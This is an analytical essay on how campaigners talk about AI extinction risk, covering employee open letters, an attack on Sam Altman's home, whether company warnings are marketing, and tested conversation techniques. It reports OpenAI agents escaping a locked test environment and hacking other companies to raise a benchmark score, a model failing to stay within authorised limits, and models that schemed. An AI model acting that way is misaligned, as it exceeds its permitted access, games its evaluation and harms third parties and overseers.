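Lab employees know things that protesters don't. In 2024, a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation for speaking about serious risks. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that, according to the group, broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. Campaigners need people like these to tell them about abandoned safety tests or hidden accidents, and employees are more likely to contact a campaigner who has not compared them to war criminals.

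Treating employees as allies is also risky, because they may enjoy the friendship, express their concern and carry on as before. Hobbhahn found that PhD students who agreed with him about the danger rarely changed what they did, even though they had much less money at stake than lab employees.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest public appeal by lab employees so far came in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

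A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 by the next day. They include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

They wrote that AI companies believe they may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. These tools would make a slowdown possible if the world ever decided it needed one.

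The letter attributes the difficulty of slowing down to "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country. It does not accuse any company of recklessness or tell anyone to resign. It also does not call for a slowdown now, although some readers took it that way. Gold reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identified several features that made the letter easy to sign: it separated preparing to slow down from actually slowing down, used the word "pace" where earlier campaigns had said "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human survival. People could therefore sign it for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that companies had to slow down together for humanity to survive. Another OpenAI employee, who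 writes as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

Signing was also fairly safe. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their employees were not defying their employers. They did not have to admit wrongdoing, and the remedy did not require them to quit. This fits what Monin and Campbell found, but it doesn't show that the wording caused the letter's success. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed people a week earlier, and many may have signed because their bosses or friends had. Nobody offered other employees a version that blamed the companies, so the two wordings can't be compared.

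The signatories were also a small share of each company's staff. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including DeepMind. Many of the rest may never have seen the letter, or may work on things largely unrelated to building models.

Nate Soares, whose talk at Harvard had raised its audience's estimates of the danger, thought the letter was still too soft. It opens by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that this is not guaranteed. Soares asked readers to imagine experts disagreeing over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse. He said the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they began a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also said the letter's phrase "emerging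 risks" could mean either AI agents that hack companies or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed but thought the ambiguity was right because it brought in more signatories.

Because the letter is ambiguous, a politician could support it, pass a law on cybersecurity and claim to have done what it asked. Competitive pressure is a real part of the explanation, but an engineer who signs the letter and then speeds up the next model adds to the pressure on every other lab. The strikers' accusation still applies to her, and by signing she has said publicly that she sees the danger.

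### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. The police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors say he was responsible for both incidents.

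KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that, according to the authorities, the suspect was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened the CEO, Sam Altman. The local prosecutor charged him with attempted murder, and an FBI official called the attack planned and targeted. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called it "property crime, at best", according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*. He pleaded not guilty in May. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that Ward blamed a mental health crisis and that the suspect's parents said his problems had begun recently.

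At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not then asking for that. Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

There is good evidence that Moreno-Gama feared extinction. Besides the document, he told a podcast before the attack that AI would probably end the human race. His illness doesn't rule this out, since someone in a mental health crisis can have sincere beliefs about AI. It is much less clear what turned the fear into violence. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged* notes that he had been active on PauseAI's online forum two years earlier, but that nobody knew which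 events or writings, if any, had prompted the attack. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. PauseAI also banned him from the forum and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for", according to Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026).

Altman responded that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Abrams (2026) argued in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who believe the world is about to end may think ordinary moral rules no longer apply, and may take risks they would otherwise avoid. She compared Moreno-Gama with the Islamic State and with Ted Kaczynski, who spent nearly 20 years bombing people in the name of destroying modern technology. She blamed both activists and company heads such as Altman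 and Elon Musk, who have used some of the most alarming language themselves.

The mechanism she describes is plausible, but her examples don't establish it. She chose people who had become violent and looked back at what they believed. By her own figures, nearly 40% of Americans said in 2022 that they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attack anyone. Talk of catastrophe could still make attacks slightly more common, and even a few would do terrible harm. To find out, researchers would have to compare enormous numbers of people who heard such talk with similar people who did not, because violence is so rare.

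Even if she is right, the warnings could still be true, and Abrams herself wants companies to be open about the dangers. Speakers can take precautions without hiding what they believe. They can say plainly that violence is wrong and that killing one executive would not stop an industry in which several companies are racing. They can offer frightened listeners something peaceful to do. They should never publish a home address or suggest that humanity's survival depends on getting rid of one person.

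### Responsibility without humiliation

Holding someone responsible means saying what they did, explaining why it was wrong and expecting an answer. Reichstadter largely did this with his demand, which named an action that Anthropic's employees could stop. His hunger strike put his own health at risk, not theirs. Humiliating someone means lowering them in front of others, whatever they answer. Miller describes how, if the field were stigmatised, landlords would refuse to rent to AI researchers, parents would disown them and nurseries would turn their children away. None of these people would be asking the researchers to explain themselves, and the children would suffer for work they had no part in.

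A critic can ask an engineer a hard question without insulting her: "Your chief executive says this technology could kill everyone. What would have to happen before you refused to work on the next model?" The critic is assuming that she has a conscience and can refuse. The question may well make her angry, because it is still a reproach, and nobody has tested whether lab employees take it better than an insult. But she can answer it, perhaps by saying that she would refuse if the company skipped a safety test, and the critic can then ask whether it ever has. She may also have a good reason for staying, and the critic should be prepared to hear it.

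## When the warning comes from the companies that build AI

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, many listeners conclude that he is promoting his product. Critics said this in 2023 about the executives who signed the one-sentence statement, and by autumn 2026 it had become one of the most common ways to dismiss the danger. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, complained that only two opinions were getting attention: that AI has a good chance of killing us all, and that saying so is "just marketing for the AI companies".

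### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* also quotes him as writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," and said that executives and senior researchers, if anything, sounded calmer in the press than in private.

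Coxon quit Anthropic after four months. Employees must stay for six months before they own any of their equity, so he left with no Anthropic shares. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, which relays his Axios interview, adds that he still owns shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety himself, but he was worried about what competition would push companies to do.

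*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek report from insider.gr, adds that in his reply he put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not on course to have one.

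Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay began with the benefits of AI, which Amodei thought could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. He noted that AI was now helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

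Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also asked companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to try to do the same with authoritarian states. He noted that Anthropic's earlier warnings had drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending regulation in one's own favour). His essay drew such accusations again, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes readings of it that ranged from a ploy before the company's share offering to a proposal nowhere near strong enough.

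### How a warning could sell shares

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argued that an industry that needs so much capital has to present its product as the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end humanity. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," Serazio wrote. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, accepted that the risks could be real and didn't accuse anybody of lying. He thought the warnings helped to sell AI whether or not Coxon and Amodei intended them to.

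A columnist who writes about persuasion for Mint, an Indian business newspaper, was more suspicious. He argued that public relations teams know frightening stories attract more attention than cheerful ones. He also thought that executives who are first to admit the danger look best placed to deal with it, so the people who caused the problem get hired to fix it. He claimed that those shaping the story never blame a particular company, which protects every company's share sale. That claim is wrong about Coxon, who blamed both of his employers by name.

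Others suspect the companies want rules that keep competitors out. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei gave this suspicion some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", because a limit on everyone's speed benefits the leading company.

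These three theories need different evidence. If the warnings work as hype, they should make customers and investors more eager. If they work by building a reputation, Anthropic should gain from looking more careful than its rivals. If they are meant to shut out competitors, the rules Anthropic asks for should burden those competitors more than itself.

### Blaming the person who reads out the number

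Psychologists have found that people dislike those who bring them bad news, even when the messenger plainly had nothing to do with it. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on this, and *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of them. In one, participants could win an extra $2, depending on whether a research assistant drew an odd or an even number from a hat. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost rated the colleague less likeable than those who won did.

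Another experiment examined the motives people attribute to someone who brings bad news. Participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. The next day, a researcher told them whether they had guessed correctly. Those who had guessed wrong liked her less and thought she had been hoping they would lose, although she could not have influenced the headline.

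John and colleagues think this happens partly because people want to make sense of chance events and can do so by blaming somebody nearby. In an imagined hospital visit, the nurse who delivered a cancer diagnosis became less likeable, but a second nurse who only booked the next appointment did not. People also disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected. Most people don't expect to hear that AI may kill everyone, so anyone who tells them can expect some suspicion, including campaigners with no financial stake in AI.

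In this research, participants disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant well. Apologizing or expressing sympathy did not help, according to Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News*.

But these experiments don't show that distrust of AI companies is only a reaction to bad news. The researcher had no power over the headline, whereas Anthropic builds the systems it warns about and earns money from them. Participants also had little reason to doubt that they had lost their 50 cents, so they presumably believed the message even though they disliked the messenger. People who call extinction warnings marketing usually doubt the message too. *Shoot the Messenger* (Bleske-Rechek, Lay and colleagues, 2021), a conference poster, gives weak evidence that a messenger's identity can also affect how people judge the message. It found that people rated the quality of information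 about sex differences or gender dysphoria differently depending on who presented it.

### Good reasons for distrust

Someone who hears about burglaries from an alarm salesman is wise to check the police figures before buying an alarm. Many people are similarly cautious about AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, 42% of people believed that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed that they do.

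Polls in the United States have had similar results. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) reported in August that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen after two years of gains, according to a recent Gallup survey. She also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. These questions were about AI and business in general, so Seismic's figure is better evidence about the developers themselves.

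One reason for distrust is that the companies know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they decide what to publish. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlighted Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

The companies' actions can also seem to contradict their warnings. In *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, Parra-Orlandoni (2026) notes that Anthropic announced its outside evaluators six days after Amodei had warned of catastrophic damage, and that the company now spoke of AI as something to assess and manage. She thinks audits and thresholds sound evasive to people who have just heard that they are in mortal danger. They may reasonably ask why the company doesn't stop. The company answers that less careful rivals would carry on,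 which also lets it justify keeping its revenue.

A woman who thinks AI companies would say anything for money can discount Amodei's warning. But she should also doubt that these companies will test their models properly or hold back a dangerous one, so she still has grounds to worry about what his company is building.

She should also discount his prediction about curing diseases, since he profits if investors believe it. If she repeats that prediction but dismisses his warning about the swarm, she distrusts him only when the news is bad.

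### What the companies lost and gained

The companies gave up a good deal in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs.

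Not all of this resulted from speaking out. OpenAI paused its training and shelved its model because of how its models had behaved. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, so neither Coxon nor Amodei can have prompted it. The pauses suggest that the companies take some dangers seriously enough to lose money over them, but a company might also hold back a model simply because another break-in would embarrass it.

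The warnings themselves probably hurt the companies too. Big Technology noted that politicians had used them to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed to grow fast to justify their valuations. If the warnings were marketing, it concluded, they were "a massive failure". Shares in AI companies then fell, partly because investors expected more oversight, according to *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), though high interest rates and doubts about profits also contributed. Estimates of Anthropic's value had been as high as $2 trillion, but by November the company was aiming for up to $1.4 trillion, Goel reported in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*.

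The sale still went well. Anthropic had planned to sell shares for $70 to $78 each, but on 19 November, the day of the listing, Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* gave an expected price of $83. The higher price is consistent with the hype theory, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue had also grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion within a year, which would attract investors to almost any company. Nobody can tell what the shares would have sold for if Amodei had kept quiet.

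How Anthropic addressed investors is better evidence of whether it thinks talk of extinction sells shares. The company's web page for the share offering opens with a passage from the founders' letter about scientific progress, economic growth and cures for diseases, then gives revenue and customer numbers. Catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI appear prominently in the prospectus, in the section on risks. American companies can face lawsuits if they leave a serious risk out of that document, so lawyers tend to include everything they can think of. Anthropic also warned there that its public positions on safety could bring it "political backlash", which suggests it sees talking about the danger as a threat to the business rather than a way to sell shares.

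Other industries avoid frightening their customers. Gioino cites research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying or maintenance work in advertisements, because these might make people think of a crash. She believes Amodei is damaging his own industry by constantly talking about safety. Amodei has denied that warnings by chief executives turned the public against AI, and blames the industry for not yet delivering the benefits it promised. Neither Gioino nor Amodei has tested their explanation, and Gioino's and Serazio's claims about the effect on sales contradict each other.

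The theory that the warnings build a reputation has better support, some of it from Amodei himself. He has told *Fortune* that putting safety first reassures corporate buyers. In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. The suspicion that the warnings are meant to bring about rules that shut out competitors remains open. In the same essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require audits, outside evaluators and speed limits. Anthropic would have to obey these too, but it could afford the audits more easily than a small company could.

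### Why the motive would not settle the question

Suppose the critics proved their case with an email in which an executive orders more talk of extinction before the share sale. That would show the company would have given the warning even if it were false. The warning would then give a listener no reason to think AI is either dangerous or safe.

Suppose a man puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% before he hears Amodei's warning. If he thinks companies are equally likely to warn of a real danger and an invented one, he should stay at 5%. If he thinks they are three times as likely to warn when the danger is real, he should go up to about 14%. He should go down only if he thinks companies are more likely to warn when there is nothing to fear. He could argue this from the example of tobacco companies, which hid the danger of their product because it was real, but he would then have to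 explain why Coxon, who had left, said that executives were playing the danger down.

A company's statements are only a small part of the evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which readers can judge without trusting Amodei. Similarly, Alberto chose to take Amodei's worries at face value because he saw enough weaknesses in the proposal itself to criticise it without guessing at its author's hidden motives.

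### What makes a messenger believable

People have reason to believe a messenger who gives something up to act on the message. In a 2018 paper in *Nature*, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues found evidence for this among volunteers promoting home solar panels in Connecticut towns. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8% more residents than those who had not. The researchers had not chosen who would install panels, so the volunteers who did may have been keener and better at persuading people, but follow-up experiments supported the idea that setting an example itself helped.

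By this standard, Coxon is more believable than Amodei, because he gave up shares two months before they would have been his. But his sacrifice has limits, because people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, as Big Technology noted. His OpenAI shares could gain value from hype, or lose it if governments acted on what he said.

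Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it has to give something up, and sometimes does not. A listener could reasonably ask for a list of the times Anthropic did so and how much it gave up each time.

Outside checks help most when the company doesn't control the checker. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a 2013 experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, according to a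 TechCrunch report that Parra-Orlandoni links to. Anthropic's video for investors has a chapter on Accenture, alongside chapters on the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb and the insurer AIG, which suggests that Anthropic and Accenture also do business together. A sceptic could fairly ask whether that relationship affects the evaluation, though it doesn't prove the evaluation is poor.

Admitting an interest can earn more trust than it deserves. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei named AI companies among the dangers and called it "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say so. This might make listeners less wary. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested such admissions in 2005 by asking people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high.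 When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough.

Agreement between opponents is harder to explain by self-interest. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that a correction of a false rumour about Barack Obama's health reform was especially persuasive when it came from a Republican, who had nothing to gain by defending the reform. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Amodei's for customers, both supported his call for pacing. But all three would gain if AI impressed investors, so their agreement does little to answer the theory that the warnings are marketing.

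Agreement from people who want to put these companies out of business counts for more. Nate Soares wants an international ban on the kind of system Anthropic is trying to build, and the hunger strikers demanded that Anthropic stop. They may have other motives for believing in the danger, but they don't stand to profit from selling AI.

None of these studies involved AI companies, and a sceptical audience may react differently to a chief executive than to a neighbour with solar panels. Still, they suggest how a campaigner could use Amodei's words at a public meeting:

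"The head of Anthropic says that AI companies must slow down. He'll be richer if you think his product is powerful, so I'm not asking you to take his word for it. You could read what METR found when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and consider why people who want to shut his company down are afraid of the same thing. If you still think the danger is exaggerated, I'd like to know which part of the evidence you doubt."

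## Talking with one person: voters, patients and lawmakers

A speaker at a public meeting can ask which part of the evidence people doubt, but she can only follow up properly by talking with one person at a time. Canvassers, therapists and doctors have developed methods for difficult conversations, and researchers have tested these far more thoroughly than conversations about AI. Some of the tests show only that people liked the conversation or the person they were talking to, not that they changed their minds.

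### Swapping stories on the doorstep

Deep canvassers talk with voters for longer than ordinary political canvassers, who make an argument and leave, and they spend much of the time exchanging stories with the voter. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) tested the method with local groups that wanted American voters to be more welcoming to unauthorised immigrants.

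The canvasser first asked what the voter thought of a policy and which considerations they saw on each side. She told a story about an immigrant she knew, and asked the voter to describe a time someone had shown them compassion when they really needed it. She showed interest in the answers and did not criticise anything the voter said, even if it was hostile to immigrants. Her questions encouraged the voter to draw their own conclusions from the stories. Then she corrected common misconceptions and explained why she supported the policy. She finished by asking whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and why.

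Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned some voters to the same conversation without the stories, and others to a one-minute chat about something unrelated. Canvassers reached 2,374 people, who later answered seemingly unrelated surveys, the last about four and a half months after the visit. Averaged across the surveys, the full conversation made attitudes to immigrants more favourable by 0.08 of a standard deviation compared with the unrelated chat. The version with only arguments moved them by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, and the gap between the two versions was statistically reliable. Voters strongly supported 33% of the welcoming policies after the full conversation, against 29% after the unrelated chat.

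The surveys measured what voters thought of immigrants, not what they thought of the canvasser. The full conversation lasted 11 minutes on average and the shorter one 5, so the extra attention might have helped. Kalla and Broockman doubt this, because a longer conversation did no better than a shorter one in their second experiment, on prejudice against transgender people. In that experiment, voters who only saw other people's stories on video changed their views as much as those who also swapped stories with the canvasser.

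Suitable stories are harder to find for a conversation about AI. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, later compared several kinds of storytelling and found support for "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experience of someone from the other group. Nobody can describe human extinction from experience, the way an immigrant can describe being an immigrant. A person worried about AI can describe how she became worried, but this tells the listener about her and not about AI. But arguments may work better for AI than they did for immigration, which American voters had been hearing about for years. Even many of Gates's interviewees were new to the idea of AI alignment.

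### Letting the drinker make the case

The American psychologist William Miller described motivational interviewing in 1983 as a way to treat problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It is based on the observation that people who are torn about a choice tend to defend whichever side someone attacks. If a therapist lists reasons to stop drinking, the patient responds with reasons to continue, and may convince himself.

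The therapist therefore asks open questions and repeats back what she has understood, paying particular attention to anything the patient says in favour of change. She might ask how important it is to him to drink less, on a scale from 0 to 10. If he says 4, she asks why he didn't say 0, and his answer will be a reason to drink less. She offers information only with his permission and then asks what he makes of it. They discuss a plan when he seems ready for one.

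In 1993 Miller and two colleagues randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a therapist who either confronted them or listened in this way. The confronted drinkers resisted more during the session. The two groups did not differ overall in how much they drank later, but clients whose therapists confronted them more were drinking more a year afterwards. The therapists may have confronted the most stubborn clients most, so only the finding about resistance clearly shows an effect of confrontation.

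Brad Lundahl and colleagues combined 119 studies of motivational interviewing in 2010. It did better than weak alternatives, such as a waiting list or a leaflet, by 0.28 of a standard deviation. Its advantage over other specific treatments was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero, though it usually took less time. The studies mostly measured what people did, which is a more demanding test than their satisfaction with the therapist.

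But a drinker usually knows what drinking is doing to him and has mixed feelings about it. Someone who has never thought about AI has no unspoken worry for a speaker to draw out. Asking people to rate their worry on the scale may still be useful. If a friend rates her worry about AI at 3, a speaker can ask why it isn't 0. He should also ask why it isn't 6, because he needs to hear her objections.

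### Showing that you have listened

Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, studied the words that make someone seem willing to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. They trained an algorithm to recognise such wording and used the results to advise writers to acknowledge what the other person said, point out areas of agreement, soften claims with words such as "sometimes", and say what is the case instead of what isn't.

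In one of the studies, government executives discussed contentious policies with one another. They considered partners who sounded receptive to be better teammates and advisers. Executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict their partners' judgments, so people seem to be poor judges of how they come across. In another study, readers found messages that followed the recipe more persuasive and preferred to work with the people who wrote them.

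People can find a message persuasive without being persuaded by it, so this paper is mainly evidence about feelings and relationships. Harvard revoked the tenure of one co-author, Francesca Gino, in 2025 after finding misconduct in four other papers. She denies it, and the findings did not cover this paper.

The recipe is also easy to misapply. According to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, when researchers tell people to sound more receptive, those people become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said. For example, "I respectfully hear your concerns" is polite but doesn't mention any specific concern.

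### How doctors give bad news

Cancer doctors often have to tell patients that they may die. In 2000 Walter Baile, Robert Buckman and colleagues published a protocol for this called SPIKES, after the initials of its six steps.

- **Setting:** The doctor finds a private room, sits down and makes sure that nobody will interrupt.
- **Perception:** She asks what the patient already understands about the illness.
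- **Invitation:** She asks how much the patient wants to know.
- **Knowledge:** She warns that bad news is coming, then gives it in plain words and small pieces.
- **Emotions:** She stops when the patient is upset and acknowledges the feeling before going on.
- **Strategy and summary:** She discusses what they can do next and checks what the patient has understood.

In 2018, Judith Johnson and Maria Panagioti reviewed trials of training doctors to break bad news, including training based on SPIKES. The training raised observers' ratings of how well doctors gave the news by 0.74 of a standard deviation and made the doctors more confident. But in a 2013 trial, J. Randall Curtis and colleagues randomly assigned 472 trainee doctors and nurse practitioners either to workshops on talking with seriously ill people or to their usual education. Patients and families rated the workshop group's communication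 no higher, and that group's patients reported somewhat more symptoms of depression. Perhaps these patients understood their situation better, but the trial can't show this.

None of this is evidence about changing minds. A patient has usually come to the clinic to find out what is wrong, and generally believes the diagnosis because the doctor has a scan and years of training. A person warning about AI has an argument rather than a scan, and her listener may not have asked to hear it. She can ask permission first, as doctors do, by saying "Would you like to hear why I'm so worried?" and accepting a no. Doctors who follow SPIKES also offer a useful example of how to say something terrible gently without being vague, because they tell the patient directly that the cancer has spread.

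### What the campaign guides recommend

Campaign groups have written their own advice for such conversations. *How to discuss AI Risks* is by the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the one-sentence statement of 2023. *Talking to friends and the public* is by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Both guides tell readers to listen first, avoid jargon, admit uncertainty and give the listener something to do.

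Research on fear appeals supports giving people something to do. The Center for AI Safety also suggests telling the story of how you became concerned. Studies of deep canvassing give some support to combining stories with listening, though they didn't test either on AI. Using plain words is a courtesy. The guides also compare AI with bridges, aeroplanes and nuclear power, and advise starting from shared values, but both approaches are untested in these conversations.

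ControlAI's guide relies heavily on quotations from the heads of AI companies, and its model reply to a sceptic is that the people who know the technology best are worried. This could help with someone who thinks the danger is science fiction, but it will not help with someone who thinks the company heads' warnings are advertising, because he will see the quotations as more of it.

The guides disagree about scripts. The Center for AI Safety warns that nobody wants to hear one and that people shut down when a speaker treats them as a potential convert. ControlAI provides sample speeches and recommends "bridging", in which the speaker acknowledges the sceptic's point and then moves to her main message. Politicians do this in interviews, and viewers notice that they haven't answered the question. Someone who raises a real objection deserves a reply to it.

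The Center for AI Safety's advice can lead to a milder version of the same fault. The Center suggests that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing control of one's life, and so are a natural way to bring up humanity losing control to AI. Some of these worries are about control, but a man who says he is worried about his wages may mean only that, and he will notice if the speaker keeps reinterpreting what he says to fit her own subject.

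When a listener doesn't seem to think extinction would be a big deal, PauseAI recommends making it personal by pointing out that everyone they care about would die. This may help someone who has only thought of "humanity" in the abstract. It won't help someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, so the speaker should find out why the listener is unconcerned before bringing up anyone's death. The Center for AI Safety advises against scaremongering for its own sake and prefers to offer hope.

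Reassurance also has to be true. The Center for AI Safety's shorter guide, *How to Talk About AI Safety*, recommends combining reassurance with concrete action because this makes the topic "feel solvable, not hopeless". A speaker who thinks humanity will probably fail can describe the action but can't honestly give the reassurance. Reassuring facts can also go out of date. The longer guide mentions that the US AI Safety Institute is testing major models before release, but the US government renamed the institute in 2025, dropping the word "safety". A speaker would need to check what the institute does now before using this line.

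### Briefing British lawmakers

ControlAI has also taken its warning to British politicians one at a time. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, described the early meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025). She and her colleagues had no contacts in Parliament, so they kept writing to members until they got a reply. Members who agreed to meet received a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two people. Most of the politicians knew little about AI beyond using a chatbot for simple tasks, and many were glad of the chance to ask "silly questions".

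García Martínez opened by showing listeners the 2023 statement and its list of signatories. She avoided starting with "AI poses an extinction risk" because they would immediately ask her how, and a policy adviser has little authority on the matter. When they looked surprised or uncomfortable, she said she had felt the same and had asked herself why the signatories were concerned. She then explained that engineers train AI systems on data rather than writing their abilities line by line, so even the developers don't fully understand the systems. She described experiments in which models had schemed, and pointed out that bridge builders must show that a bridge is safe before anyone uses it.

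One parliamentarian replied that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests answering such a claim by asking, "Do you think boards always function perfectly to prevent harm?" This gently brings out an assumption, but it is slightly unfair because nobody thinks boards always work, and the parliamentarian may only have meant that they usually do.

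In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that another parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, she mentioned possible next steps earlier in the conversation. The main request was to support a short public statement. It begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

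Staffers and MPs who saw an early draft said nobody would put their name to a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes feared they were right, but kept the word because leading experts used it to describe the danger. About one in three of the lawmakers she had met by May 2025 supported the statement. By February 2026, after 140 first briefings, it had more than 100 supporters.

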